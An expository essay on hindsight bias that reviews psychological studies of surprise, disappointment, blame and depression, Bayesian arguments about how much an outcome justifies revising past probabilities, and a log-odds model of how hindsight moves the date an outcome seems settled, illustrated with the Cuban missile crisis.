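Fluency and the strength of an explanation normally go together, since good explanations tend to come quickly. Sanna, Schwarz and their colleagues separated them by asking people for either two or ten explanations of an outcome. People who gave two showed more hindsight bias. If only content mattered, the result would have been the opposite, because ten reasons provide more evidence than two that the outcome was coming. But finding ten reasons is hard, and people apparently concluded that an outcome so hard to explain could not have been so obvious. When they had to explain an outcome that had not happened, the struggle to find ten reasons made the actual outcome seem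 more foreseeable.

Roese and Vohs report that these effects disappeared when the researchers encouraged people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. The reasons on the page were the same, but people interpreted the difficulty differently. In another experiment, people showed hindsight bias more often when the questions appeared in easy-to-read colours, which have nothing to do with causes. Fluency therefore contributes something that causal-model theory cannot explain. But Roese and Vohs link fluency mainly to foreseeability, and easy reading gives people much less reason to think that a war had to end as it did than to think that they knew the answer to a quiz question.

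### Surprising outcomes

Surprise could increase the bias by making people look for an explanation, or reduce it by giving them good evidence that they did not expect the outcome.

Mark Pezzo proposed that whether a surprising outcome comes to seem inevitable depends on whether people manage to explain it. He distinguished the surprise people feel when they first hear of an outcome from the surprise that remains after they have tried to make sense of it. Suppose a strong football team loses to a weak one. A fan who learns that the goalkeeper was ill may decide that the defeat was likely all along. If he finds no such explanation, he stays surprised, and may even underestimate the chance he would have given the weaker team before the match. When everyone expected the outcome, there is nothing to explain, and people's judgment of how likely it was can change little.

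Calvillo and Gomes tested this with animations of traffic, some of which ended in a crash. First-time viewers stopped the animation as soon as they were certain that a crash was coming. People who had already watched it to the end estimated when a first-time viewer would stop it. A separate group rated how surprising each crash was. Unsurprising crashes produced no hindsight bias. People who knew the outcome thought that first-time viewers would notice the danger earlier than they really did if the crash was moderately surprising, and later if it was highly surprising.

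Pezzo's account predicts this pattern. Because other people had rated how surprising the crashes were, Calvillo and Gomes could not call a crash "surprising" after seeing that it produced no bias. But they didn't measure whether anyone had managed to explain the crashes, so it is an inference that people made sense of the moderately surprising ones and gave up on the others. Pezzo's account risks becoming circular if the only evidence of a successful explanation is that the bias appeared.

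Fischhoff found larger multipliers for unlikely endings. This is compatible with a reversal for very surprising outcomes, because none of his endings was that surprising. Even the least expected had an average foresight probability of 6.3 per cent, and a student who wanted to explain it could draw on many facts in the passage.

### Disappointment and inevitability

The explanations so far apply even to people who don't care how things turned out. People who wanted a different outcome have another reason to see the actual one as inevitable, since losing something hurts less if they never had a chance of getting it. Tykocinski (2001), in *I never had a chance*, called this retroactive pessimism and looked for it in two studies.

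In one study, people imagined hurrying to a shop to buy a watch they wanted before a discount ended. Those who imagined arriving too late judged that their failure had been almost inevitable, while those who imagined arriving in time judged that their chances had been closer to even. The other study was about Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, which Benjamin Netanyahu lost. People judged each candidate's chances before and after the vote, and Netanyahu's supporters overestimated his opponent's earlier chances more than the opponent's own supporters did.

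Tykocinski and Steinberg later asked people to imagine missing a flight by either 10 or 50 minutes, at a cost of either 30 or 435 dollars. People then judged statements about how they could have caught it, for example by checking in their suitcase the day before. When the loss was large, people who missed the flight by 10 minutes rated such steps as less likely to have helped than people who missed it by 50 minutes did. This is the opposite of what the story implies, because time saved at check-in is much more likely to make up for a delay of 10 minutes than one of 50. Unlike assimilation or anchoring, a wish to stop thinking about a narrow miss would produce this pattern, although people were only imagining the loss.

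The evidence from the 2020 US election is mixed. In *Emotional aftermath of the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024) asked people beforehand how many of the 538 electoral votes each candidate would win, and about three weeks later asked them to recall their answers. The analysis covered 272 people. For Joe Biden's total, Republicans recalled forecasts that were on average 11.9 votes closer to the result than their real ones, while Democrats recalled forecasts that were 1.4 votes further away. For Donald Trump's total, the shift in recall did not differ between the parties.

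That is odd, because each person's figures had to add up to 538, so anyone who moved Biden's total towards the result also had to move Trump's towards it, apart from any votes given to a third candidate. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol suggest that news coverage concentrated on Biden's total, but the figures would still have had to add up to 538. The participants' ratings of emotion don't fit neatly either. After the election, Republicans reported less positive feeling about election night than Democrats did, but no more negative feeling. The study measured only what people remembered predicting, so it can't show whether Republicans came to see the defeat as inevitable.

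### Blame and foreseeability

Someone who loses his job may worry that, if the lay-off was easy to foresee, he should have looked for other work or saved some money. Mark and Mellor (1991) asked three groups how foreseeable a round of lay-offs had been: workers who had lost their jobs, workers who had kept them, and other members of the community. Those who had lost their jobs thought it the least foreseeable. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as defensive processing, in which people play down how predictable a bad outcome was so that it does not look like the result of their own bad decisions.

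Mark and Mellor could not choose who lost a job, so the groups may have really known different things. Workers who saw the lay-offs coming may have left in time or made themselves hard to dismiss. Those laid off would then include more people who had been surprised and were accurately reporting it. Mark and colleagues later used a stock market game, which avoids much of this problem. Two people played with hypothetical stock while a third watched. One player had a large gain or a large loss, and the other had a small gain. Players with a large loss rated their result as less foreseeable than the observers did, and less foreseeable than players with a large gain rated theirs. This supported the prediction in *I couldn't have seen it coming* (Mark, Boburka and colleagues, 2003) that a bad outcome seems less foreseeable to the person it happens to than to other people.

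Defensive processing can also affect how people recall their forecasts. In *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, Pezzo and Beckstead had 153 students estimate how likely 30 events were to happen to them within two months, and later recall their estimates. Among the events that happened, hindsight bias was smaller for bad ones.

A bad outcome increases the bias in some studies and reduces it in others. In *Controllability and hindsight components*, Blank and Peters compare two ways to reconcile these findings. The first is that the effect depends on control. People who could have influenced the outcome fear blame, so they say they could not have foreseen it. People who could only watch, such as voters after an election, are free to say that it had to happen. The second is that the effect depends on which component of the bias researchers measure. Disappointment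 makes the outcome seem more inevitable, while fear of blame makes it seem less foreseeable, and both can happen in the same person.

Measuring both components for the same event can help to decide between these explanations. Leipzig's disappointed supporters judged the outcome inevitable but unforeseeable, which fits the explanation based on components. But the two explanations are compatible, since how much control someone had may affect how much blame there is to avoid.

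A larger study, *Depressive Symptoms and Cognitions of Foreseeability and Inevitability of Personal Events* (Rothfeld, Bayen and Schaper, 2026), found a different combination. In the spring of 2020, during Germany's first lockdown, the researchers asked 681 people to think of the worst and the best thing that had happened to them because of the pandemic. On a seven-point scale, people rated the bad event 0.84 points more inevitable than the good one, as retroactive pessimism would predict. They also rated it 0.25 points more foreseeable, although defensive processing predicts the opposite. Rothfeld and colleagues suggest that people felt they had little control over events in the pandemic and so had no blame to avoid.

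That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. People rated each event only once, after it had happened, so nobody knows how far their views had moved. The good and bad events also differed in kind. The bad ones were often loneliness, illness or cancelled plans, and the good ones were often better relationships or more free time. A stay-at-home order may really have made loneliness more certain than a better marriage.

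### Depression

If people normally protect themselves by seeing bad outcomes as unforeseeable, depressed people may do so less. In *Hindsight bias in depression*, Groß, Blank and Bayen (2017) ran two experiments in which people with different levels of depressive symptoms imagined themselves in everyday situations that ended well or badly, such as finding a hotel room better or worse than expected. For bad endings, but not good ones, people with more symptoms rated the outcome as more foreseeable and more inevitable, and remembered expecting worse than they actually had.

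According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Negative Outcomes Spur the Depressed to Say ‘I Saw It Coming’*, people with few symptoms of depression rated the bad endings as hardly foreseeable and not inevitable. The low foreseeability ratings fit defensive processing, but retroactive pessimism would have led these people to call the bad endings inevitable. Control may again be the reason they did not. The people in the stories had some influence over what happened, and someone who thinks he can choose a better hotel next time gains little from believing that the bad room was unavoidable.

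In a survey about real events, Rothfeld and colleagues found no link between depressive symptoms and how foreseeable or inevitable people rated what had already happened to them. The sample was large enough to detect even a weak correlation and included 89 people with severe or extremely severe symptoms. When people imagined events that might still happen, those with more symptoms rated bad events as more inevitable and good ones as less so, but symptoms explained only about 1 per cent of the differences in these ratings. The link between depression and judgements of past events may therefore be limited to imagined situations, or to situations in which people have some control.

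Surprise could also explain the results for people with few symptoms, without any self-protection. People who generally expect things to go well are more surprised when they don't, and very surprising outcomes produce little hindsight bias or even reverse it. The same could be true of the laid-off workers and of the players who lost heavily in the stock market game. Pezzo and Pezzo combined the two ideas and argued that motives affect which explanations people look for. Someone who can easily blame a bad outcome on outside forces will make sense of it and come to see it as likely. If the only explanation at hand is his own mistake, he may reject it and attribute the outcome to bad luck, unless the mistake is too obvious to deny. To separate self-protection from surprise, researchers would have to compare people who were equally surprised by a bad outcome but differed in how much of it was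 their fault.

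## How much an outcome should change our view of the past

Explaining why people revise their view of the past does not show that they are wrong to do so. An outcome is evidence about the conditions that produced it. If a bridge collapses under an ordinary lorry, it was probably weaker, and so more likely to collapse, than its inspectors believed. Refusing to draw this conclusion would also be a mistake.

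Whether a revision is rational depends on the question. The collapse is good evidence about how likely the bridge really was to fall, so it can justify revising that estimate. It gives no reason to change a correct answer about what the inspectors would have said the day before, because they could base their judgment only on what they knew then. People who give their current estimate of the likelihood as the inspectors' answer show hindsight bias, even if that estimate is excellent.

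### A worked example

Suppose a workshop owner buys a second-hand pump without knowing which of two equally common seals is inside. The pump has an 80 per cent chance of failing within a year if it has the old seal and a 20 per cent chance if it has the new one, so the owner puts the chance of failure at 50 per cent. The pump then fails within the year.

Of 100 such pumps, 50 would have the old seal and 50 the new. If 40 of those with the old seal fail and 10 of those with the new one do, 40 of the 50 failed pumps have the old seal. The owner should therefore now think it 80 per cent likely that his pump had the old seal. His best estimate of the chance of failure rises from 50 to 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and this rise of 18 points is entirely justified. If the pump had lasted the year, the same reasoning would have lowered the estimate to 32 per cent.

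If someone asks the owner what he would have said when he bought the pump, the right answer is still 50 per cent. That was a good forecast, and he could not have improved it without opening the pump.

Suppose the two seals differ less, with failure rates of 60 and 40 per cent. The owner again starts at 50 per cent, but after a failure his estimate should rise only to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent. The forecast and the outcome are the same as before, but the justified rise is 2 points instead of 18.

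### The general rule

The foresight judgment is the average of the chances that a person considers possible, each weighted by how credible it is. Call this average m. The variance, v, measures how far those chances are spread out, and is the weighted average of their squared distances from m. Once the outcome has happened, the estimate of how likely it was should be

m + v/m

The formula works because each hypothesis gains credibility in proportion to the chance it gave the outcome. The new estimate is therefore the average of the squared chances, m² + v, divided by the average chance, m. In the first pump example, both chances are 0.3 away from 0.5, so v is 0.09 and the estimate rises by 0.09/0.5, or 0.18. In the second, both are 0.1 away, so v is 0.01 and the estimate rises by 0.02.

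The less sure someone was of the true chance, the more they may revise their estimate of it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should not change their estimate after one toss, because v is zero. At the opposite extreme, a coin that has already landed under a cup is certainly heads or certainly tails, so when the cup comes off, the estimate for the side that shows should go from 50 to 100 per cent. A philosophical determinist could say the same of every event, since he thinks earlier causes had already settled it. The question "How likely was it really?" therefore has a clear answer only if one says which facts about the earlier moment to hold fixed. For the pump, the relevant fact was the type of seal.

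Because the formula divides v by m, the same uncertainty justifies a larger rise for an unlikely outcome. Someone who is unsure by 9 points either way can justifiably raise an estimate of 10 per cent to about 18, but an estimate of 50 per cent only to about 52. So the larger multipliers Fischhoff found for unlikely endings are not in themselves evidence of error.

### What this means for the 1975 experiments

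Fischhoff acknowledged that his first experiment might reflect learning. He imagined a judge who already knew of four wars indistinguishable from the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas had won. When this judge hears of another Gurkha victory, he can justifiably raise his estimate of their chance of winning above 50 per cent. If he began by treating every possible chance as equally credible, his estimate rises to 57 per cent. Fischhoff doubted that such learning explained his results, and suspected that people mostly read the inevitability into the evidence.

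With four possible endings, an outcome started at 25 per cent on average, and the average rise in the experiment was 10.8 points. Under the rule, that rise would be justified for a student who thought the true chance was equally likely to be about 9 per cent or about 41. Such uncertainty would not be unreasonable after reading 150 words about an unfamiliar war. The much larger rise for the British victory would require a student to be equally unsure between about 6 and 62 per cent. Fischhoff did not ask the students how sure they were, so the first experiment cannot show how much of the rise was an error.

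In the other two experiments, Fischhoff asked students what they themselves, or others, would have answered without knowing the ending. A British victory may be evidence about British soldiers, but it could not change answers that uninformed students had already written down. Yet the average rises were almost as large as in the first experiment, so learning about the war does not excuse them.

### Hedden's defence of hindsight bias

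In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers how strongly the evidence available at the time supported the outcome. A juror has to judge this when deciding whether a railway company should have expected a derailment. By Hedden's definition, the juror has hindsight bias if knowing about the derailment raises her estimate of how strongly the company's evidence pointed to it. If hindsight bias is instead defined as only the unjustified part of such a shift, it can never be rational, so part of the dispute is about the definition. Hedden's substantive claim is that the justified part is often larger than psychologists assume.

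His first argument has two premises:

1. People who judge an event afterwards seldom have all the evidence that those involved had beforehand.
2. Evidence supports true claims more often than false ones.

It follows that someone who learns that an event happened should think it more likely that the evidence she hasn't seen pointed towards it.

Hedden supports the first premise with an experiment by Hastie and colleagues about a derailment. Participants received expert testimony on possible causes, an official declaration that the track was hazardous, and the company's appeal against that declaration. A long-serving railway worker would still have known things that no briefing could convey. But the premise does not hold for Fischhoff's first experiment, because he asked students to judge probabilities based on the passage, and they all had the whole passage.

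Hedden thinks that denying the second premise leads to scepticism about knowledge in general. He allows exceptions, such as a demon who plants misleading evidence. Accidents can be a more ordinary exception, because people act on warnings. If the staff had had strong signs that a train would derail, they would probably have repaired or closed the track. The accidents that do happen will therefore include a disproportionate number that nobody had good reason to expect. The derailment may even be evidence that the warnings were weak, unless the company was one that ignored warnings, which is what the jury has to decide.

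Hedden's second argument applies even to someone who has all the evidence, because that person can still be unsure how strongly it supports a conclusion. He imagines a researcher with data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the calculation. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9 per cent chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1 per cent. The researcher settles on 50 per cent, then learns that the person has the cancer. She should now be almost certain that the first version was right.

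This example relies on a symmetry in probability theory. If clouds make rain more likely, then rain makes it more likely that there were clouds. Likewise, if learning that the evidence strongly supports an outcome should make someone more confident of the outcome, then learning of the outcome should make her more confident that the evidence strongly supported it.

One objection is that a perfectly rational person would already know what the evidence supports, since she could work it out by reasoning alone. Hedden replies that if hindsight bias is irrational only by this standard, it is no more embarrassing than failing to see every consequence of one's beliefs. He also doubts the standard. Suppose a perfect reasoner learns that her coffee contains a drug that causes 99 per cent of people to make subtle logical errors without noticing. She should not be certain of her proofs, even if she is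 immune. Hedden admits that this does not settle the matter.

Even if both arguments succeed, they show only the direction in which a person should revise, not how far. The rule for chances also applies to uncertainty about what the evidence supports. The cancer researcher may go from 50 to 99.8 per cent because she was torn between two extremes, but a juror who was fairly sure how to read the testimony may revise only a little. Hedden accepts that people can revise too far, or for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as protecting their self-esteem.

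Some experiments on the causes of hindsight bias suggest that people do not revise their views as a rational learner would. Easy-to-read colours made the bias more common, although legibility is not evidence of what anyone could have predicted. People who learned of the Hutu victory without a fact to explain it seem to have revised their views too little, since the victory was still evidence that the Hutu had been the stronger side.

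Hedden also warns that hiding the outcome from jurors may make their judgments less accurate. That is true only if jurors who know the outcome revise their views by roughly the right amount. If they typically revise far too much, hiding the outcome could still make their judgments more accurate.

### Guessing at a forgotten forecast

Hedden extends his argument to what people actually believed. Their confidence usually follows their evidence, at least roughly, so an outcome that suggests the evidence for it was strong also suggests that people expected it. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an online essay, similarly argues that people who are unsure exactly what they think and trust their own judgment should conclude, when something happens, that they had expected it more than they would otherwise have thought.

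In a discussion of *only fools avoid hindsight bias* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the probability someone assigned at an earlier date is a fixed quantity. That is true, but the person can still be unsure what it was. If they have forgotten their forecast and their judgment is fairly good, the outcome is evidence of what they predicted. They don't need that evidence if they remember the forecast or have it in writing.

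This could excuse part of the error in Fischhoff's second and third experiments, since the students did not know what uninformed students had answered, but it seems to excuse only a small part. In Fischhoff's published averages for his first experiment, uninformed students gave the four outcomes that really happened an average probability of 26.6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for all outcomes. Knowing what had happened should therefore have raised an estimate of uninformed students' answers by only about 1.6 percentage points, though four events are a very small sample.

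The rule gives a more generous estimate. For the 16 printed outcomes, the average guesses of students who had not been told the ending were typically about 10 points away from 25. Someone who knew only this, and who assumed that students' forecasts were accurate on average, could justify raising a guess by about 4.4 points. The students in the third experiment raised theirs by 8.7 points, although they had also read the passages and so had less reason to rely on the ending.

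### Hindsight bias as a side effect of learning

Hedden's argument concerns what people ought to conclude. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) made a related claim about what people actually do. In *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?*, they proposed a model in which people learn from the outcome, and hindsight bias appears when they use their improved knowledge to reconstruct an old judgment. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) illustrate this with a colleague named Peter, who bet that Al Gore would win the 2000 US presidential election and later recalled having picked George W. Bush.

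In the model, Peter chooses by going through a few cues, starting with the one he trusts most, and stops at the first that separates the candidates. He doesn't know which candidate would be better for the economy. He thinks Gore lacks charisma but has no view on Bush's. Neither man is a sitting president. Gore belongs to the party in power, so Peter picks him on the fourth cue. After the election, Peter has forgotten his choice and goes through the cues again. Bush's victory has now led him to think Bush has charisma, so he stops at the second cue and concludes that he must have picked Bush.

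If charisma helps candidates win, Peter can reasonably infer from the victory that Bush may have charisma. His mistake is to use that belief when he reconstructs a choice he made without it. The model therefore explains how sensible learning can make people wrong about what they thought before.

Hoffrage and colleagues tested the model in two studies. People's knowledge shifted towards the feedback they had received, and the model accounted for 75 per cent of the cases in which hindsight bias or its reverse occurred. Helping people recall what they had originally known reduced the bias. In later computer simulations, Hertwig and colleagues found that the model produced less bias when it started with more knowledge, even if that knowledge was false, presumably because false beliefs also leave fewer gaps for the outcome to fill.

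If learning causes the bias, people should show it even when they never see the answer to the question they estimated, as long as they learn something useful about the subject. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*. People estimated the populations of a set of countries, received information, tried to recall their estimates, and then estimated the populations of new countries. In the second experiment, one group saw the true figures for the countries they had estimated, and another saw figures for different countries. A third group saw the true figures for the countries they had estimated, but falsely labelled, for example as film budgets. A fourth saw no figures.

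The first two groups remembered their original estimates as closer to the truth than they were, and they also made better estimates for new countries. The other two groups did neither. The second group never saw the answers to its own questions, so its members could not have anchored on them. The third group saw those same numbers and its recall did not shift, so seeing a number does not seem to be enough to cause the shift.

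Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, repeated this experiment with the sugar content of food, which people know more about. They analysed answers from 300 people, and the irrelevant figures this time were supposedly the longitudes of European cities. Kreis (2025), in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, the dissertation that includes the study, gives these results:

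| What people saw | Recalled estimates | Estimates for new foods |
|---|---|---|
| True figures for the same foods | 2.9 g closer to the truth | 6.6 g closer |
| True figures for other foods | 2.3 g closer | 3.7 g closer |
| The same figures as longitudes | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| No figures | No reliable change | No reliable change |

These figures overstate the typical distortion because the researchers left out every estimate that someone recalled exactly, about a third of those in the first two groups.

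The table also shows that learning is not the whole explanation. People's recalled estimates improved less than their estimates for new foods, but the two should have improved equally if people had simply estimated the sugar content again with their new knowledge. Kreis and colleagues suggest that people also drew on memory traces of their original answers. The researchers showed all the figures before the recall questions began, and they acknowledge that anchoring might matter more if the two alternated.

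Kreis and colleagues conclude that hindsight bias reflects learning "rather than a cognitive error". Their experiment shows both, since people learned something true about sugar but gave a wrong account of what they had said about ten minutes earlier. How much the error matters depends on what people want to know. Kreis points out in her dissertation that the bias need not stop people from learning facts, but may do harm when they have to notice the gap between what they expected and what happened.

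It is also uncertain how far the result extends to wars and elections. Blank and Nestler's *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias* describes the model of Hoffrage and colleagues as one of memory, not of how people judge an event's probability. Figures for 32 foods are also a much better guide to the next food than one colonial war is to the next war.

### Events that happen only once

A researcher can look up the right answer to a question about sugar and check whether someone's estimates have improved, but there is no correct probability to look up for the outcome of the war in Nepal. Fischhoff asked who could refute a person claiming that the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s had been 7 per cent, or 98.6. Because no such war happened, we can rule out only 100 per cent.

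For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much of a revision is justified. Suppose two historians each give a peace treaty a 50 per cent chance of holding, and after it holds, both say that its chance had been 68 per cent. If the first had thought the chance equally likely to be 80 or 20 per cent, her whole revision is justified. If the second had thought it equally likely to be 60 or 40 per cent, only 2 points of his 18-point revision are justified, and the other 16 are hindsight bias. Both gave the same forecast and the same later judgment, so we cannot use those numbers to tell whose revision was justified.

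A researcher could ask the historians beforehand which probabilities of the treaty holding they considered credible, and use their answers to calculate how much each could justifiably revise after learning the outcome. But this would show only whether the revision is consistent with their earlier beliefs, which could be wrong. A historian who was far too unsure about the treaty may revise a great deal and still be consistent. If there were hundreds of similar treaties, the researcher could compare the forecasts with how often the treaties held. A single treaty is enough to check whether the historians remember their forecasts correctly, but not to determine what its chances were.

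## How the bias moves the date at which an outcome seems settled

When a historian raises her estimates of how likely a treaty was to hold, she will usually also think its success was settled earlier, because the higher estimates reach, at an earlier date, the level she counts as settled.

### From a probability to a date

Suppose a department store is losing customers to a rival, so its chance of closing grows every year. This growth is easiest to describe with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a given number always adds the same amount to the log-odds. If the log-odds of closure rise by r a year, the odds multiply by about 2.7 every year when r = 1 and grow by about 28 per cent a year when r = 0.25.

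Say that closure counts as settled once its probability reaches 90 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1. Now let hindsight multiply every estimate of the odds by k. A judge who knows that the store closed will reach 9 to 1 when someone without that knowledge has reached only 9/k to 1. The uninformed odds need some time to grow from 9/k to 9, and the informed judge's inevitability date is earlier by exactly that time:

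ln(k)/r years

In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning the outcome multiplied the odds by 1.96 on average. With that value of k, the informed judge says 90 per cent when the uninformed one would say 82. How much time this makes up depends on how fast the odds were growing:

| Rise in log-odds per year (r) | Time from 50 to 90 per cent | Inevitability date moves earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.6 months | 2 months |
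| 1 | 2.2 years | 8 months |
| 0.25 | 8.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.05 | 44 years | 13 years |

The same bias makes the outcome of a fast process seem settled two months too early, and that of a slow one more than a decade too early. But in every row the shift is about 31 per cent of the time the outcome took to go from even odds to 90 per cent.

The threshold does not appear in the formula, so hindsight moves the date by the same amount whether a judge calls an outcome settled at a probability of 75 per cent or 90 per cent. The judge who uses 75 per cent will still give an earlier date.

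### Limits of the formula

The formula illustrates how a modest bias could shift a date by years, but it can't be used to measure the error in any real date. Fischhoff's multiplier came from short texts about outcomes that uninformed students had thought between 6 and 44 per cent likely. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the shift depends on how hindsight changes estimates between 80 and 90 per cent, which he did not test. His multipliers tended to be smaller for likelier outcomes, and if k is close to 1 when the uninformed estimate is 82 per cent, the date hardly moves.

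The formula is more reliable for estimating when an outcome became more likely than not, because an informed judge reaches 50 per cent when the uninformed estimate is about 34 per cent, which is well inside the range of the experiment.

The value of k also varied between outcomes, from 1.2 to 3.5, so the shift for the store with r = 0.25 could be anywhere from about nine months to five years. For some judgments k may even be 1, which would fit the largely unchanged inevitability ratings in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*. Some of the shift may also be a justified response to the outcome.

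If people called an outcome inevitable only once its probability reached 100 per cent, knowing the outcome could not make that date seem earlier by doubling the odds. A probability of 100 per cent means infinite odds, and doubling finite odds never makes them infinite. But few people seem to use the word so strictly when they judge when a war or a bankruptcy became inevitable.

The formula also assumes that the odds rise steadily. If a court ruling raises a store's chance of closing from 60 to 97 per cent in one day, an informed judge may put the previous day's chance at 75 per cent instead of 60, but both judges will still date the point of inevitability to the ruling. Where the odds go up and down, a small bias can cause a large error. For example, an election candidate's chances might stand at 85 per cent in March, drop to 40 in June after a scandal, and recover to 90 in October. A judge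 who knows that she won, and whose odds are 1.96 times as high, puts the March figure at 92 per cent. He therefore dates inevitability to March, while the uninformed judge dates it to October. He could avoid most of this error by asking for the date after which her chances never again fell below 90 per cent, because that date must come after the June drop.

### Comparing whole curves

*Hindsight bias redefined* (Fessel, Epstude and Roese, 2009) reports the most direct test of the shift. In four experiments, people followed events in a video or a short written story and judged how likely the outcome was at specific moments. They judged the same moments in foresight and in hindsight, which produced two inevitability curves showing the estimated likelihood of the outcome at each moment.

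The hindsight curve might lose the foresight curve's steady upward trend, climb too steeply or too gently, or have the right shape but sit in the wrong place on the time axis. Fessel and colleagues measured all of these differences. The hindsight judgments reproduced both the trend and the slope well, and the only bias was in the timing of the curve as a whole.

A constant multiplier would produce this pattern if the log-odds were rising steadily. Adding ln(k) to a straight line of log-odds raises the line without changing its slope, which looks the same as shifting it to earlier dates. The match gives some support to the formula, but it does not supply a value of k for real history, because someone who has just watched a video has seen every stage in order, within minutes, and can still remember some of her doubts.

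Fessel and colleagues also objected to the phrase "knew it all along", because their participants remembered having been unsure. A viewer may remember correctly that she was unsure who would win a race, but be wrong about when her doubts ended. Asking people only whether they had been certain would miss this error.

### The Cuban missile crisis

For most historical events, nobody recorded how likely the outcome seemed at each earlier date, so there is nothing to compare hindsight estimates with. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) instead compared two ways of asking experts about the same past event.

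On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He imposed a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts when a peaceful end to the crisis had become inevitable, or when a more violent one had become impossible. The experts also judged how the probability of peace or of war had changed during the crisis. Their judgments about peace form an inevitability curve. Their judgments about war form an impossibility curve, which shows how likely they thought the alternatives to the actual outcome still were at each point.

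If the crisis had to end in either peace or war, asking when peace became inevitable is logically the same as asking when war became impossible. On any given day, the probabilities of peace and war should add up to 1.

In the first experiment, with 76 participants, the probabilities given for peace and for war added up to 1.19, 19 percentage points too many. Separate groups gave the two figures, so no individual expert had contradicted himself. The total was probably too high because people focus on the evidence for whichever outcome they are asked about. Someone explaining why peace was coming thinks of Kennedy's choice of a blockade over an air strike, while someone estimating the likelihood of war thinks of the American spy plane that a Soviet missile shot down over Cuba on 27 October.

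If the 19-point excess is split evenly, the peace group puts peace at 59.5 per cent and the war group puts war at 59.5 per cent, which leaves 40.5 per cent for peace. The odds of peace are then about 1.47 in the peace group and 0.68 in the war group, a ratio of about 2.2. A less even split gives a larger ratio. The wording of the question therefore changed the odds at least as much as learning the outcome did in the average comparison of Fischhoff's first experiment.

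Tetlock and Lebow also expected the wording to move the dates, with participants giving an earlier date for peace becoming inevitable than for war becoming impossible. The average dates did differ in that direction, at 26.9 October for peace and 27.5 October for war. But the gap was only about 14 hours and could easily have arisen by chance (reported p = .15), so the experiment did not confirm the prediction.

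This doesn't conflict with the excess in the probabilities. The odds change very fast in a 13-day crisis, so even a large disagreement about probability changes the date only a little. If the two groups' odds of peace differed by a factor of 2.2, and the probability of peace rose from 50 to 90 per cent in a little under two days, we would expect their dates to differ by 14 hours. The end of the crisis may well have been that quick. It also left the experts little room to disagree, since nobody could sensibly give a date after 28 October.

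If the averages are taken at face value, peace became inevitable just before the day the spy plane's pilot died, which many historians consider the most dangerous day of the crisis. But an average can fall on a day that few of the experts chose.

### Splitting up the alternatives

People tend to give a general possibility a lower probability than the total they give its parts when they judge each part separately. A traveller might think she has a 10 per cent chance of missing her train. If she is asked about particular causes, she might say 6 per cent for traffic, 5 per cent for oversleeping and 4 per cent for going to the wrong platform, which adds up to 15 per cent. Psychologists call this kind of breakdown "unpacking". It reminds people of ways something could happen that they would otherwise overlook.

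Tetlock and Lebow used unpacking in their second experiment, with 64 participants. Experts divided the violent endings of the missile crisis into narrower ones, by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, how many people it killed, and whether it stayed conventional or became nuclear. The probabilities they gave to these narrower endings added up to more than the probability experts gave to a violent ending as a whole. With the probability of peace added, the total was well above 1.

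The exercise can change the date at which war seems to have become impossible, because an expert who gives war a higher probability will also think it remained possible for longer. Suppose war counts as impossible once its chance falls below 5 per cent. An expert who thinks only of "war" may judge that this happened on the evening of 27 October. One who has just imagined a local commander in Cuba firing without orders, a clash at sea and a second spy plane shot down may judge that it did not happen until Khrushchev's broadcast.

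In the third experiment, the experts traced probabilities over centuries for the rise of the West, the process by which Western Europe and its offshoots came to dominate much of the world. Unpacking had a similar effect. The experts judged the alternatives to Western dominance more likely when they considered them separately.

The formula gives the largest shifts for slow processes such as the rise of the West. If the log-odds of Western dominance rose by 0.01 a year, getting from 50 to 90 per cent would take about 220 years, and a multiplier of 1.96 would move the inevitability date 67 years earlier. That could move it from well after Columbus's first voyage to before it. Historians disagree about which causes mattered, so they disagree about r, and nobody can observe the process a second time to find out who is right.

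Experts with a strong need for closure, meaning a preference for a definite answer over continued doubt, tended to resist suggestions that history could easily have gone differently, especially when those suggestions threatened a general theory they held. Unpacking, or judging the alternatives one by one, had more effect on experts with a weak need for closure. Such people are less likely to declare an outcome inevitable too soon, but more likely to end up with probabilities that can't all be true. If an expert gives the alternatives to peace a probability of 40 per cent when judging them together and a total of 70 per cent when judging them one by one, the increase is not evidence that the crisis was more dangerous.

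All the experts in these experiments knew the outcome, so Tetlock and Lebow had no comparison group without that knowledge, and they had no estimates from October 1962 to check the answers against. The results show that the date at which an outcome seems settled depends on the question asked, but not how far any of the dates was from what a well-informed observer would have said at the time. We also cannot tell from the total of 1.19 whether the experts gave too much probability to peace, to war or to both.

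Even when someone made an estimate during the Cuban missile crisis, we may know of it only from later recollections. Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's advisers, wrote in 1965 that the president had put the chance of war at between one in three and even, which implies a 50 to 67 per cent chance of peace. But Sorensen published this figure three years after the crisis ended peacefully, and it isn't tied to a particular day of the crisis.

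### Recognising a blurred picture

Hindsight can distort a recognition date even when nobody thinks the outcome had to happen. Roese and Vohs give the example of a manager who hires a man with solid credentials and good recommendations. He does poorly and loses the job after a year. Senior management reviews the decision, concludes that she should have noticed several "warning signs" before hiring him, and marks her down for it. This in effect places the recognition date before he started work.

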